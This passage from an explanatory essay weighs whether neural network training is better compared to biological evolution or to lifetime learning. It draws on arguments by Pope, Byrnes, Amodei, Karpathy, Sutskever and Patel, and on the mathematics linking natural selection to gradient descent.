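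Developers put most of their compute into one large training run, and every step of it changes the weights they will keep. Evolution works more like starting millions of learners from scratch, letting each take a billion steps, deleting them all and then making one small change to the design. Even training methods with an inner and an outer loop divide their compute far more evenly than evolution does. Pope cites one, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, that used 10 to 40 times as much compute in its inner loop as in its outer loop. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner loop's compute and got about the same performance.

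Developers usually start each new model from random weights, which discards the training of the previous one. Pope replies that each leading model uses several times more compute than the last. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used about 11% as much compute as the newest, so reusing their training would save little. He still thinks that AI progress could speed up sharply, for instance if AI systems took over AI research or gathered their own training data, but he argues that human evolution is not evidence about whether this will happen.

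A reader later asked whether reasoning models had revived the comparison with evolution, because they may write a very long chain of thought before RL changes their weights. Another reader pointed out that gradient steps can use the contents of the chain, whereas selection can't write what an animal saw into its genes. The model also keeps its knowledge from one attempt to the next. By Pope's count, a human life has about 12,600 times as many updates as a 100,000-token attempt has steps.

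### Separate training runs

Pope also rejects arguments like Yudkowsky and Soares's, which treat contraception and artificial sweeteners as evidence about AI. In the version he attacks, humans trained in their ancestral environment and were then "deployed" in the modern one, where their behaviour stopped serving reproduction. He answers that no individual went through both stages. A hunter-gatherer and a modern child each start learning at birth, from different experiences. They are two training runs on different data, so different results would be unsurprising. Alignment researchers worry instead about a single trained system that meets unfamiliar input and starts to behave badly.

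The distinction is sound, but evolution did carry some preferences from the old environment into the new one. Children are born with a liking for sweetness that helped their ancestors find ripe fruit and now leads them to soft drinks. In Byrnes's table, that liking is part of the code, like the reward function an engineer writes for a Pac-Man player. A reward that works well in one setting may produce the wrong behavior in another, so the problem remains when training is compared to a lifetime, but it lies in the reward. Byrnes expects serious difficulties in giving an AI the right goals whichever comparison is correct. Pope thinks human learning is much more informative about AI than evolution is, but still not very informative.

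### The dispute over culture

Pope's essay won first prize in a 2023 contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy, and two critics replied at length. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that almost any historical comparison would fail if one difference in mechanism were enough to dismiss it. He also argued that everyone would worry less about AI if civilization had grown slowly and steadily over millions of years and people had devoted themselves to spreading their genes, so the actual history must count as evidence for concern.

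Pope answered with a point about probability. Let *J* be the human jump in abilities and *G* the hypothesis that learning systems have a general tendency to make such jumps. Observing *J* multiplies the odds of *G* by

*p*(*J* | *G*) / *p*(*J* | not *G*).

Pope takes Soares to believe that the jump would have been very unlikely without a general tendency, which makes the likelihood ratio enormous. Pope thinks the jump was almost certain either way once people could pass on what they learned, because so much learning had been going to waste. The ratio is then about 1, and the jump is no evidence for or against *G*. If the jump's probability without a general tendency was one half, the odds of *G* should at most double. Pope considers Mowshowitz's alternative history close to impossible, so he doesn't count its absence as evidence. Mowshowitz accepted that a nearly inevitable jump would be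 poor evidence and that people should then discuss its causes directly, but he didn't agree that the jump had been so inevitable.

They also disagreed about what it would take to repeat the jump. According to Pope, a developer would have to create an inner optimizer deliberately, leave human values out of its objective, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. Mowshowitz thought most of this was unnecessary, because an inner system that was better than the outer one at the relevant tasks could be dangerous whether or not anyone had intended to build it. Pope replied that his list covered only jumps with the same cause as the human one, not every way AI could go wrong. That answers the objection, but it means the essay can offer reassurance only about jumps with that cause.

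The AI researcher Jan Kulveit disputed the argument's biology. Many animals pass on more than their genes: the young imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams to their offspring. In parts of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the nerve cells respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform it, which Kulveit takes as a sign of a large capacity for learning by imitation. If passing on more knowledge was such an easy gain, it is odd that only humans made a sudden jump in abilities. Perhaps the decisive step was something else, such as language that combines symbols, or culture becoming a second process of evolution with many brains searching at once. Kulveit concludes that nobody understands the jump well enough to rule out a similar one in AI.

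In reply, Pope distinguished a fixed head start from a growing one. Suppose the young of some species can absorb at most 10 units of knowledge from their parents. Every generation then starts 10 units ahead of where genes alone would put it, and after 1,000 generations the lead is still 10. If each generation could instead add 10 lasting units to what it inherited, the lead would reach 10,000. Pope thinks other animals have the fixed lead and only humans have the growing one. He added that the jump required discarded learning to be available, but that it may have required other conditions too.

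Kulveit found Pope's revised claim more plausible but less informative about AI. He doubted that animals had reached the limit of what they could pass on, and thought it more likely that the drawbacks of passing on more outweighed the benefits. A new form of communication can also make an old channel far more useful, as modems did for telephone wires built to carry voices. Joseph Henrich argues in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* that genes and culture have shaped each other for more than a million years, which is another reason to doubt that genes simply built the brain and culture then took over.

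Kulveit's objections weaken Pope's forecast more than they weaken his comparison of training with lifetime learning. Whatever caused the jump in human capabilities, natural selection affects a brain's wiring only through genes, whereas gradient descent changes a network's connections directly, as lifetime learning does.

### Starting from random weights

The comparison is weakest at the start of training. A network begins pretraining with random weights and makes nearly useless predictions, while a newborn animal already has reflexes, drives and a brain divided into specialized regions. Byrnes can treat some of this innate structure as the equivalent of code, since developers also choose a network's layout before training. He compares the arrangement of regions in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, to the design choices behind an image-recognition network, and guesses that hundreds or a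 few thousand bits would be enough to specify that arrangement.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on a draft of Byrnes's essay, thinks this gives engineers too much credit. Evolution shaped the hundreds of regions that most human brains share. In an artificial network, training can make some layers specialize in vision and others in language without anyone planning it. Gradient descent is then doing what evolution has already done for a newborn, so this part of training has no counterpart within a lifetime. Its size depends on how much animals know at birth, which researchers dispute.

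In research on Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, networks did about as well when almost all inner-loop learning was removed, because the outer loop had already given them useful starting weights. If animals depend as much on the brains they are born with, comparing pretraining to childhood leaves out much of what makes a child's learning possible.

The objection is weaker for later training. When a company trains an existing model further on the company's documents, the weights are no longer random, and the network already has structures for handling language. But the model also has far more knowledge than a newborn, so it is more like an adult starting a new job.

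## The case that pretraining falls between the two or matches neither

A network that starts from random weights has to acquire both what a newborn already has and what a child later learns. Two views start from this fact, and people often confuse them. One is that pretraining does part of what evolution does and part of what childhood learning does, so it falls between them. The other is that pretraining gets its results in a way that neither process does, so it has no counterpart in biology. If pretraining is intermediate, it should share some properties with both processes, and evidence about animals would partly apply to it, but we can't assume this if it has no counterpart.

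### Amodei's scale

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out the intermediate view in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*. He began with the puzzle that pretraining needs far more text than a person ever sees, yet a trained model given a million tokens of input learns and adapts well within that input.

Amodei's tentative answer is that models start out much closer to blank slates than people, who get many of their expectations about the world from evolution. He arranged the human processes on a scale and placed a language model's stages in the gaps:

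| Human process | Language model process |
|---|---|
| Evolution | |
| | Pretraining and RL |
| Long-term learning | |
| | In-context learning |
| Short-term learning | |
| Immediate reaction | |

He saw no reason why the two columns should line up, and he accepted that some kinds of human learning have no match in a model. Biology has to divide the work between genes and brains, but developers can copy weights, so they don't have to split training at the point where evolution ends and childhood begins.

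Amodei later compared in-context learning to learning on the job, but said in-context learning was a little weaker and shorter-term. He told Patel that reading a million words would take him days or weeks (about 67 hours at 250 words a minute). Earlier in the interview, Patel had suggested that AI made fast progress in programming because the code serves as an external memory, which few other jobs may offer. Amodei answered that this showed how much a model can learn from its context. A programmer may need six months to get to know a company's code, but a model can read it. But Patel's video editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's, which no codebase or similar record contains.

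### Karpathy's "crappy evolution"

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving programme, came to a similar position from engineering. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away*, that he calls pretraining "crappy evolution". A zebra can run after its mother within minutes of birth because evolution built in that ability. Nobody knows how to rerun that evolution for a machine, but developers can train a network to imitate internet documents, which also builds in a good deal of ability. In a post that MarketNews republished, Karpathy describes pretraining as one candidate solution to the "cold start problem", which is that a network's billions of weights need a rich training signal before trial and error can begin to work.

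Karpathy had run into this problem at OpenAI when he tried to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent pressed keys more or less at random and hardly ever earned a reward. If a task takes ten correct actions in a row, and the agent chooses each one at random from 20 options, it will succeed about once in 10 trillion (20¹⁰) attempts. Developers now build such agents on top of a pretrained language model, whose first guesses are sensible.

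"Crappy evolution" therefore describes pretraining's role in supplying a starting point for later learning. Karpathy is wary of taking the comparison with animals any further, because models come from a very different process.

Karpathy also told Patel that pretraining does two unrelated things. It stores knowledge, and it builds procedures inside the network, including those for in-context learning. He would like to keep the procedures, which he calls the "cognitive core", and remove much of the knowledge. He guesses that a billion weights would then be enough for a very capable model. Too much knowledge can get in the way. When Karpathy wrote his own routine for combining gradients from eight chips, coding models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. In 2025 he found them of little use for such unusual code. By June 2026 he was saying that working software increasingly "comes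 out on a tap" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Karpathy makes the intermediate view more exact by describing a mixture rather than a single process with intermediate properties. In his account, the same weights hold both procedures for learning, like those evolution might supply, and facts like those people pick up during their lives. Patel objected that evolution gives animals a way to find knowledge rather than the knowledge itself, and Karpathy agreed that Patel was right to press the point. If researchers could remove most of a model's facts and it still learned from its context as well as before, that would support the mixture view.

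### Training on the output of finished minds

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that he did not think pretraining had a human analogue (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). Patel suggested two candidates, the first 13 to 18 years of life and 3 billion years of evolution. Sutskever saw similarities with both and said that pretraining is an attempt to fill both roles, but he thought the differences were large. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model has and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make.

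Evolution may also have given people something that is hard to get from text. Sutskever recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suspected that emotions shape people's *value function*, their running estimate of how well things are going. This estimate lets people learn before they know the final result. He thought a model might acquire something similar from pretraining, but he wasn't sure.

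Pretraining also differs from evolution and lifetime learning in the data itself. Sutskever described pretraining data as the world as people have projected it onto text. Karpathy similarly calls language models ghosts rather than animals because they learn by imitating what people have put on the internet. He describes this as supervised learning, in which the learner receives the right answer for each example, and notes that animals almost never learn this way.

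Pretraining can use records of behaviour that evolution and learning have already shaped. In a chess game between two grandmasters, each move reflects a nervous system that evolution built, years of practice, and centuries of analysis by other players. A model trained to predict the moves learns from the results of all this without playing a game, because each prediction can be compared with the move that was played. Natural selection had no such record to work from, and produced eyes by favouring animals that happened to see slightly better. A young zebra gets sensations and rewards, but not a list of the decisions an adult zebra's brain would make.

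Pretraining reconstructs human abilities from the traces they leave in writing. The amount of text it needs measures how hard that reconstruction is for present methods. It is only weak evidence of how hard it was for evolution to produce those abilities, or how hard it is for a person to develop them without such a record.

The choice of data may also explain why models' abilities appeared in an odd order. Animals could see and move about for hundreds of millions of years before any of them wrote, and children walk before they read. Language models became fluent writers while robots still struggled with housework. Patel points out in a June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, and their robots still can't perform complex,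 open-ended tasks. Nobody would expect this order from evolution or childhood, but it makes sense if models learn best what people have written down. The order is a result of what developers train on, however, and gradient descent on other data might produce a different one.

The contrast with animals is weaker for humans, since children learn to speak from fluent adults and spend years at school studying what other people worked out. But they use this material differently from a model in pretraining. Karpathy told Patel that a book prompts its reader to think further and perhaps discuss the ideas with friends, whereas the model only predicts the next token. Children can also ask questions and choose what to explore. Gwern writes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that this could in theory account for the whole difference in how much data children and models need, but he doesn't find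 what children actually choose especially informative. Steven Byrnes, commenting on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), denies that the brain does any "true" imitative learning. A child who copies a word hears only the sound and has to find the mouth movements that produce it, while gradient descent directly changes a model's weights to make the recorded output more likely.

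Patel brought up Quintin Pope's argument that humans advanced quickly once culture let them pass on what they had learned. He suggested that language models get this benefit automatically, because each new one can train on the same text as the last. Karpathy only partly agreed. Pretraining gave models the products of human culture but not the process that created them, and he said that as of 2025 models had no culture of their own and none wrote books for other models to learn from.

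In *The space of minds* (2025), Karpathy gives a further reason to doubt both comparisons. He considers the training objective more important than the hardware or the learning algorithm, because it determines where a long optimization ends up. Animals are under pressure to be competent at many tasks, because failing at any of them can be fatal, whereas a model can miscount the letters in "strawberry" and survive. Models are instead under pressure to imitate text, then to earn rewards on particular problems, and then to please users, as companies test different versions on many people and keep the more popular ones. Karpathy calls this commercial evolution. The last step is a form of selection, but among versions of a product and for popularity.

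The point about imitation applies fully only to pretraining. RL can lead a model to solutions that no person has written down, and Sutskever had heard that companies were using more compute for RL than for pretraining by late 2025. But RL can strengthen a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one, and to do that the model still relies on what it has learned from people.

### What a place in between predicts

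Amodei's scale has no unit, so it is hard to test where pretraining falls on it. Data is one possible measure. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Pretraining therefore uses roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person takes in by adulthood. But evolution can't be measured this way, because natural selection doesn't operate on tokens.

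The scale could instead rank processes by how much detail their training signal contains. Pretraining would then be far from RL, whose single score for a whole attempt is more like natural selection's count of surviving offspring. In Karpathy's description of RL, a model may try a maths problem a hundred times and reach the right answer three times. Training then makes every step in those three attempts more likely, including the mistakes.

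*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* describes discussion of whether pretraining resembles the evolution of vision and movement as intuitive speculation, though forgivable in a field that is still mostly pre-scientific. Even so, the intermediate view has some testable consequences.

If models need so much data mainly because they have to learn what evolution gave people, then people's advantage over models should be greatest in skills their ancestors needed, and small or absent in recent ones. Sutskever told Patel that evolution may well explain human vision. He believes that at five he could recognize cars well enough to drive, though he had spent most of his life at home and seen little variety. But maths and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them reliably. He concludes that people may have a better way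 of learning. In that case, some of pretraining's need for data comes from a weaker learning method.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives more weight to what people know beforehand. It describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognize things such as ladders, keys and monsters. The time people took to finish rose from under two minutes to more than 20, even though they still had their basic vision and their sense of how objects behave. The experiment shows that prior knowledge matters a great deal, but it doesn't show how much of that knowledge came from evolution, since people learn about keys and ladders during their lives. Sutskever's example has a similar weakness, because a student who learns algebra quickly has already had years of schooling.

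In Amodei's scheme, nothing in a model corresponds to long-term learning. This also suggests that a model should do well at tasks its developers trained it for and tasks it can learn from one long input, but badly at skills that take a person months to acquire and that nobody has written down. Comparing either in-context learning or training with a whole lifetime hides this gap, because each comparison matches some process in the model to long-term learning.

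In early 2026 Patel rated language models at about seven out of ten for one video-editing task, picking the best clips from a transcript, but he couldn't coach them over time as he would an employee. Amodei thought longer contexts could help and described the obstacles as engineering problems, such as finding enough memory to serve long inputs. He also saw a good chance that developers would achieve continual learning within a year or two. Patel pointed out that people had reported worse results with very long contexts. Amodei replied that this can happen when developers train a model on short inputs and then serve it with long ones.

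In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes doubts that any length of context would turn in-context learning into long-term learning. A longer context would give a model more to work with, but a learner that weighs hypotheses by Bayes' rule can do no better than the hypotheses available to it, and he thinks the right one is far outside those that imitation provides.

### Why developers still build RL environments

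Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that training on outcomes a program can check would be a doomed approach if developers were really close to a humanlike learner. He put a version of this argument to Amodei. If pretraining is like evolution, he said, its enormous use of data may be excusable, but the resulting model should then be able to learn an office program on the fly. He asked why companies instead teach models one program after another in RL environments, which are simulated tasks, such as filling in a spreadsheet, that score what a model does.

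Amodei answered that Anthropic doesn't aim to cover every skill. GPT-1, an early language model, was trained on about a billion words of mostly literary text and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web and generalized much better. He remembered giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line to the numbers, though it had never seen that exact task. He expects RL to generalize better in the same way as developers extend it from maths contests to code and then to many other kinds of work.

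His answer fits the comparison with evolution, since a varied environment favours a general learner over a fixed set of habits. He also concedes that the learner is unfinished, which is much of what Patel suspected. Developers could test the two positions by training a model in environments for 50 office programs and then giving it only the manual for another. If the model managed nearly as well with the new program, it would have learned a general ability, whereas if it needed a new environment, it would have learned 50 separate skills.

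By June 2026 Patel firmly held that models learn skills separately. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* he writes that each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who produce examples and scoring guides. He rejects the idea that evolution was humanity's pretraining, partly because the genome is too small to hold a model's weights. Even if the idea were right, he argues, it would explain only why pretraining needs so much data. He thinks a pretrained model still needs 100 professors to learn another programming language, while an educated person doesn't. This continuing need for experts counts against the intermediate view more directly than the total amount of pretraining data does, because on that view a model should have to catch up with evolution only once.

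*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* seems to contradict Patel. It reports that a leading model can often pick up a new notation from one example and use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once. Both accounts could be correct, because Patel is counting the data needed to change the weights lastingly, while in these examples the model learns temporarily from context. People can learn a language or a tool from modest experience and remember it for years, and no form of model learning on Amodei's scale matches that combination.

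The money spent on environments is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose users open a billion sessions that each require a 100,000-token manual. A model with *N* weights that read the manual every time would process 10¹⁴ tokens, using about 2*N* × 10¹⁴ operations. RL takes about 8*N* operations per token, including both generating attempts and learning from them, so the same compute would be enough to train on 25 trillion tokens. Developers can save some compute by storing and reusing the processed manual, but for a popular program, training may still be cheaper. Patel himself notes that companies can afford very inefficient training when the cost is spread over billions of sessions. They might therefore build an environment for spreadsheets even if the model could learn them perfectly well from a manual. Environments for rare tasks would be better evidence that models can't learn on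 the fly, because the cost of building them would be spread over too few sessions.

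## Whether the shared mathematics of selection and gradient descent settles the matter

Buckman supports the comparison between gradient descent and evolution by arguing that, under certain assumptions, evolution's average step follows the gradient of fitness. This claim is correct, and several researchers have proved versions of it. But it doesn't show that gradient descent must correspond to natural selection rather than to learning within a lifetime, because the same rule also describes other kinds of learning. Two processes can also follow the same path while using very different amounts of resources.

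### Lande's equation

In the 1970s the biologist Russell Lande described selection with an equation that already contains a gradient. For an inherited trait that varies along a bell curve,

Δz̄ = *G* ∇ln *W̄*.

Here z̄ is the population's average trait value, and Δz̄ is its change over one generation. *G* is the genetic variance, the part of the trait's variation that offspring can inherit, and *W̄* is the population's average fitness. The gradient ∇ln *W̄* is the rate at which log average fitness rises as the average trait increases. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls this "literally gradient ascent". The gradient descent step, θ ← θ − η∇*L*(θ), has the same form, with the learning rate η in place of the genetic variance and the negative loss in place of log fitness.

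Suppose the log fitness of an animal with trait *z* is −0.05(*z* − 10)², so the best value is 10. The population's average is 4 and its genetic variance is 0.5. At 4 the slope of log fitness is −0.1 × (4 − 10) = 0.6, so selection moves the average by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, to 4.3. One step of gradient ascent on the same function, starting from 4 with a learning rate of 0.5, also arrives at 4.3.

Selection can raise the population's average trait without any part of the population calculating the slope. If half the animals have a trait value of 3.29 and the other half 4.71, the average and variance are the same as before, and the second group leaves about 2.3 times as many offspring as the first. If offspring match their parents, the second group's descendants make up 70% of the next generation, and the average rises from 4 to 4.28 although no animal's trait changes.

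The step of 0.3 is an approximation that works when selection is weak, which here means that the population is narrow compared with the fitness peak. Lande's equation uses fitness averaged over the whole population, which makes the peak slightly flatter, so the exact step is 0.286. With a variance of 5, the approximation would give a step of 3 instead of the exact 2.

With several traits, *G* becomes a matrix that also records how the traits vary together. Suppose selection favours longer legs, with a slope of 0.6, and doesn't act directly on arm length. If leg length has a genetic variance of 0.5 and a genetic covariance of 0.2 with arm length, legs lengthen by 0.3 and arms by 0.12. A trait with no genetic variation can't respond to selection. A developer can choose the learning rate, but a population's genetic variance depends on mutation and earlier selection.

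### Random changes to a single network

Lande's equation describes populations of organisms. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied neural networks instead, asking what happens if random mutation replaces the calculation of gradients. Their procedure adds a small random number, with variance σ², to each weight. It keeps the changes if the loss doesn't rise. If the loss rises by Δ*L*, it keeps them with probability e^(−βΔ*L*) and otherwise undoes them, so a larger β makes it less likely to keep changes that raise the loss.

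The random changes would average out to zero if the procedure kept them all. But it rejects some of the changes that raise the loss, and it rejects more of them where the slope is steeper, so the remaining changes point downhill on average. For very small changes, the average movement per trial is

−(βσ²/2) ∇*L*,

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

Individual trials are much noisier than the average. With a slope of 0.6, β = 10 and σ = 0.01, the average movement is 0.0003 per trial, but a typical random change is 0.01, over 30 times as large. The average movement adds up to more than the accumulated noise only after about 1,100 trials. If the procedure accepts only changes that don't raise the loss, the average movement still follows the gradient, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

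Whitelam and colleagues checked the result on a network with 90 weights that learned to reproduce a sine wave. Single runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it. The match also held for a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights. It eventually broke down with larger mutations, and averaging over more runs couldn't restore it. Whitelam and colleagues add that more complicated schemes, such as those where networks in a population exchange information, don't reduce to simple gradient descent.

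Grimmer accepts the mathematics but thinks it has no scientific use for evolutionary biologists. The rule for accepting changes comes from statistical physics, where 1/β is a temperature, but populations have no such temperature.

### The dispute over Sourbut's models

Oly Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, offered models that look more like reproduction. In the simplest, a parent splits into an exact copy and a slightly mutated one. One of the two, more often the fitter, becomes the next parent. Mutations are extremely small and equally likely in every direction, and a genome's fitness never changes, so the average step points along the gradient of fitness. A second model replaces individuals with populations in which each mutation either spreads to everyone or disappears before the next one arises. A third allows many mutations to spread at once, provided individuals exchange genes and the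 population eventually mixes.

Sourbut called the result an equivalence between natural selection and stochastic gradient descent, but warned that none of its assumptions is wholly true of real organisms. A commenter objected that the word "equivalence" was too strong.

- The size of the step differs. In Sourbut's models the learning rate itself can depend on how steep the slope is, whereas in plain gradient descent it doesn't.
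- The noise differs. In SGD it comes from the sample of data used at each step. Suppose two weights have no effect on the average loss, but every single example pushes both up or both down. SGD will always move them together, while random mutations will move them independently.
- Steps of realistic size differ. A gradient step depends only on the slope at the starting point. Selection compares the actual fitness of parent and mutant, which also depends on how the landscape curves between them.

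The commenter also thought the gradient's appearance was no surprise, because when a model's mutations favour no direction, only the slope of the fitness function can supply one. If the appearance of the gradient were enough to show equivalence, almost any optimizer that doesn't calculate curvature would be equivalent to gradient descent.

Sourbut replied that very simple models can capture the essential features of a process. Developers often use variants of gradient descent that change the step size, and Sourbut doubted that these details affect the conclusions people want to draw from the comparison. Weights could also move together if the model included a range of environments that favoured some combinations of traits. Sourbut acknowledged not having shown that the noise was the same, and later said the result places selection in the broad class of stochastic gradient methods.

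That weaker claim survives the objections, but the last objection matters more than Sourbut's reply allows. A fitness landscape might have a narrow peak with a height of 1 and a variance of 0.1, and a broad peak with a height of 0.8 and a variance of 10. A population with a variance of 0.5 would have an average fitness of about 0.41 if centred on the narrow peak and 0.78 if centred on the broad one. Selection can therefore favour the lower peak, because many offspring of parents on the narrow peak are much less fit than their parents. Gradient descent with very small steps climbs whichever peak it starts on, regardless of the peak's width.

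### Proofs from population genetics

*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) starts from a model that biologists use for adaptation after a change in the environment. The model assumes that each organism carries one copy of its genes, that selection is strong compared with chance, and that mutations are rare enough to compete one at a time. The corresponding algorithm tries many random changes to a network's weights and keeps the best. If the loss is smooth, the steps are tiny and the number of candidates grows without limit, the best candidate approaches the step that SGD would take, because among all points a given short distance away, the one directly against the gradient has the lowest loss.

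This answers the objection about noise, because the candidates compete on the same sample of data that SGD would use. But the theorem yields SGD's step only with infinitely many candidates, an assumption that hides how much search it takes to find that step.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, gives the most general result. It begins with the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average into a part due to changing frequencies and a part due to changes in the individuals themselves. From this Frank obtains

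Δθ = **M** **f** + **b** + ξ.

The force **f** is the slope of performance, and the metric **M** rescales the step in each direction. The bias **b** covers other steady influences, such as momentum carried over from earlier steps, and ξ is noise. In natural selection, **M** is the matrix of variances and covariances in Lande's equation. In Newton's optimization method, **M** is the inverse of the curvature. Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent, rescales each weight's step according to its past gradients and adds momentum.

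The formula also covers Bayesian updating. Suppose 20% of a population carries a variant, and carriers leave twice as many offspring as non-carriers. In the next generation the variant's share is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.8), or 33%. If a hypothesis has a prior probability of 20% and makes the evidence twice as likely as its rival does, its posterior probability is also 33%. Likelihood enters the calculation exactly as relative fitness does.

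Frank calls the law a notational partition of change, not an empirical hypothesis. It is useful because it makes methods easy to compare. The law also fits selection, Newton's method and Bayesian reasoning, so its fit to gradient descent can't show which biological process corresponds to gradient descent. Grimmer makes the related criticism that the law can divide an optimizer into parts but doesn't identify which evolutionary mechanism, if any, would produce them. The law also doesn't explain where the noise comes from.

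### The noise that evolution requires

Grimmer's own derivation starts from a large population that reproduces without sex. Each generation multiplies the share of every genotype by its fitness and then spreads the genotypes out a little through mutation. Fitness may change between generations, much as each gradient step uses a new sample of data, but it doesn't depend on how common a genotype is. (Grimmer's separate model of childhood mortality is one example of a suitable fitness function.)

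Following the whole population would take too much calculation, so Grimmer follows a small group within it whose genotypes form a narrow bell curve. The group's average obeys the same rule as before, with its variance as the learning rate. Mutation adds an amount μ² to that variance every generation, so the learning rate would keep growing until the group was too wide for the approximation to hold. To prevent this, the simulation picks a narrower subgroup at random and follows that instead. The subgroup's average usually differs from the group's, and biologists call this kind of random shift genetic drift.

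The amount of drift is therefore not a free choice. If *V* is the variance now and *V*′ the variance in the next generation, the random shift must have variance

*W* = μ² − (*V*′ − *V*).

With *V* = 0.5 and μ² = 0.02, holding the learning rate steady requires noise with a variance of 0.02. Cutting the learning rate to 0.4 raises the required noise to 0.12, because the simulation has to discard more of the group. Raising it to 0.52 requires no noise, and it can't rise faster than that because only mutation supplies new variation. With this noise and some small adjustments, SGD and many approximations of Newton's method simulate a single evolving lineage. Combining all such lineages, weighted by fitness, recovers the whole population exactly.

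Adam needs a larger change. Its momentum is a running average of past gradients, so it can keep moving the weights when the current gradient is zero. A population can't do the same, because only mutation and drift can change it when no genotype has an advantage. Grimmer replaces momentum with extra variance along the direction in which the lineage has recently improved. The lineage then moves faster in that direction if selection still favours it, but the directed movement stops if selection has stopped. Adam's rescaling of each weight also has to use only earlier gradients, because a random draw from a group can't depend on the gradient at the chosen subgroup's new position.

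On a standard test function shaped like a curved ridge, the modified Adam reached the peak, as ordinary Adam did. This result doesn't make ordinary Adam a model of evolution. Grimmer shows how to turn an optimizer into a faithful simulation of an asexual population, which is useful for studying evolution on a computer. The changes Adam needs are evidence that ordinary training, including pretraining, differs from selection in identifiable ways.

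### Why the rule doesn't fix the level

These proofs weaken one objection to comparing the two processes, that evolution is blind while gradient descent has a direction. Random mutation followed by selection also has a direction on average. But the proofs don't establish that pretraining corresponds to evolution rather than to lifetime learning.

Whitelam and colleagues' procedure involves one network, with no population, births or inheritance. A violinist who slightly varies bow pressure and keeps the variations that sound better follows much the same procedure. Insofar as brains learn by keeping small changes that improve the result, they also approximate a gradient, and by using detailed signals about their errors, they may approximate it more closely than evolution does. A proof that links gradient descent to mutation and selection therefore links gradient descent equally well to trial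 and error in a single animal.

Trained models can also contain the same kind of rule. In some small transformers, for example, the attention layers carry out gradient steps on the input. Selection, practice and in-context learning can therefore all share this mathematical form. If pretraining would be about equally likely to have the form whether it is more like evolution or more like lifetime learning, finding it there is no reason to prefer either comparison.

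The choice between the comparisons depends on facts that the equation leaves out, such as what each process changes and what remains afterwards. In Lande's equation, z̄ could be leg length or the strength of a newborn's grip. In gradient descent, θ includes every weight in a network, some of which may store facts such as the name of a capital city. Sourbut similarly distinguishes what natural selection mostly acts on, the genome, from the intelligence an animal develops during its life. Because so much of that intelligence develops after birth, Sourbut compares genomes to training settings, reward models or learning schedules rather than to finished minds. This is close to Byrnes's table, in which the genome corresponds to code, even though Sourbut's proof is a standard argument for the comparison with evolution.

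### The price of a step

The proofs also give little information about how much computation is needed to find a gradient. Suppose a developer wants the gradient for a model with a billion weights but can only run the model and record the loss. Changing one weight at a time and measuring the effect would take a billion forward passes, plus one for the original model. Backpropagation, the usual method of calculating gradients, works backwards through the network and finds all billion slopes together. As in the earlier estimate of training compute, the full calculation takes about as much computation as three forward passes, however many weights the model has.

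Randomly changing all the weights at once doesn't remove this difference. One method multiplies each random change by the resulting change in loss and averages the products. The average points towards the gradient, but with few trials it is almost entirely noise. For *N* weights and *K* trials, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly 1/√(1 + *N*/*K*). The table applies this to a model with a billion weights, using the same sample of data for every method.

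| Method | Cost in forward passes | Angle from the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | About 3 | 0° |
| Changing each weight in turn | 1 billion | Close to 0° |
| 3 billion random changes | 3 billion | About 30° |
| 30 random changes | 30 | About 89.99° |

An estimate from only 30 trials takes little compute, but a step along it makes very little progress. If the loss curves equally in all directions, the best such step reduces the loss by about 30 billionths as much as the best gradient step. Matching that gradient step would take about 33 million of these steps, or a billion trials.

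Keeping only the best of many random candidates can be even less efficient if the aim is to find the gradient itself. By Kucharavy and colleagues' formula, the chance that a random direction lies within 30 degrees of the gradient is one in 15 with three weights, about one in 3,500 with ten, and about one in 10³¹ with 100. They call this accuracy unrealistic above 100 dimensions.

A search can still make progress without closely approximating the gradient. Kucharavy and colleagues trained a network with 9,854 weights to recognize handwritten digits, using just 20 random candidates per step, and it passed 60% accuracy after 800 steps. They point out that large networks have many acceptable solutions and that SGD's steps, which are based on small samples, often point in very different directions. With samples of four images, the most common angle between two possible steps was about 80 degrees.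 About half of random changes improved a network with random weights, but at the end of training all random changes were harmful.

A simple count of trials understates the advantages of an animal population, whose members live at the same time and each test a whole genome, so evolution doesn't need a separate animal for every gene. But selection still gets its information only from which animals survive and reproduce, and Haldane's count of selective deaths is one way to measure the resulting loss to the population.

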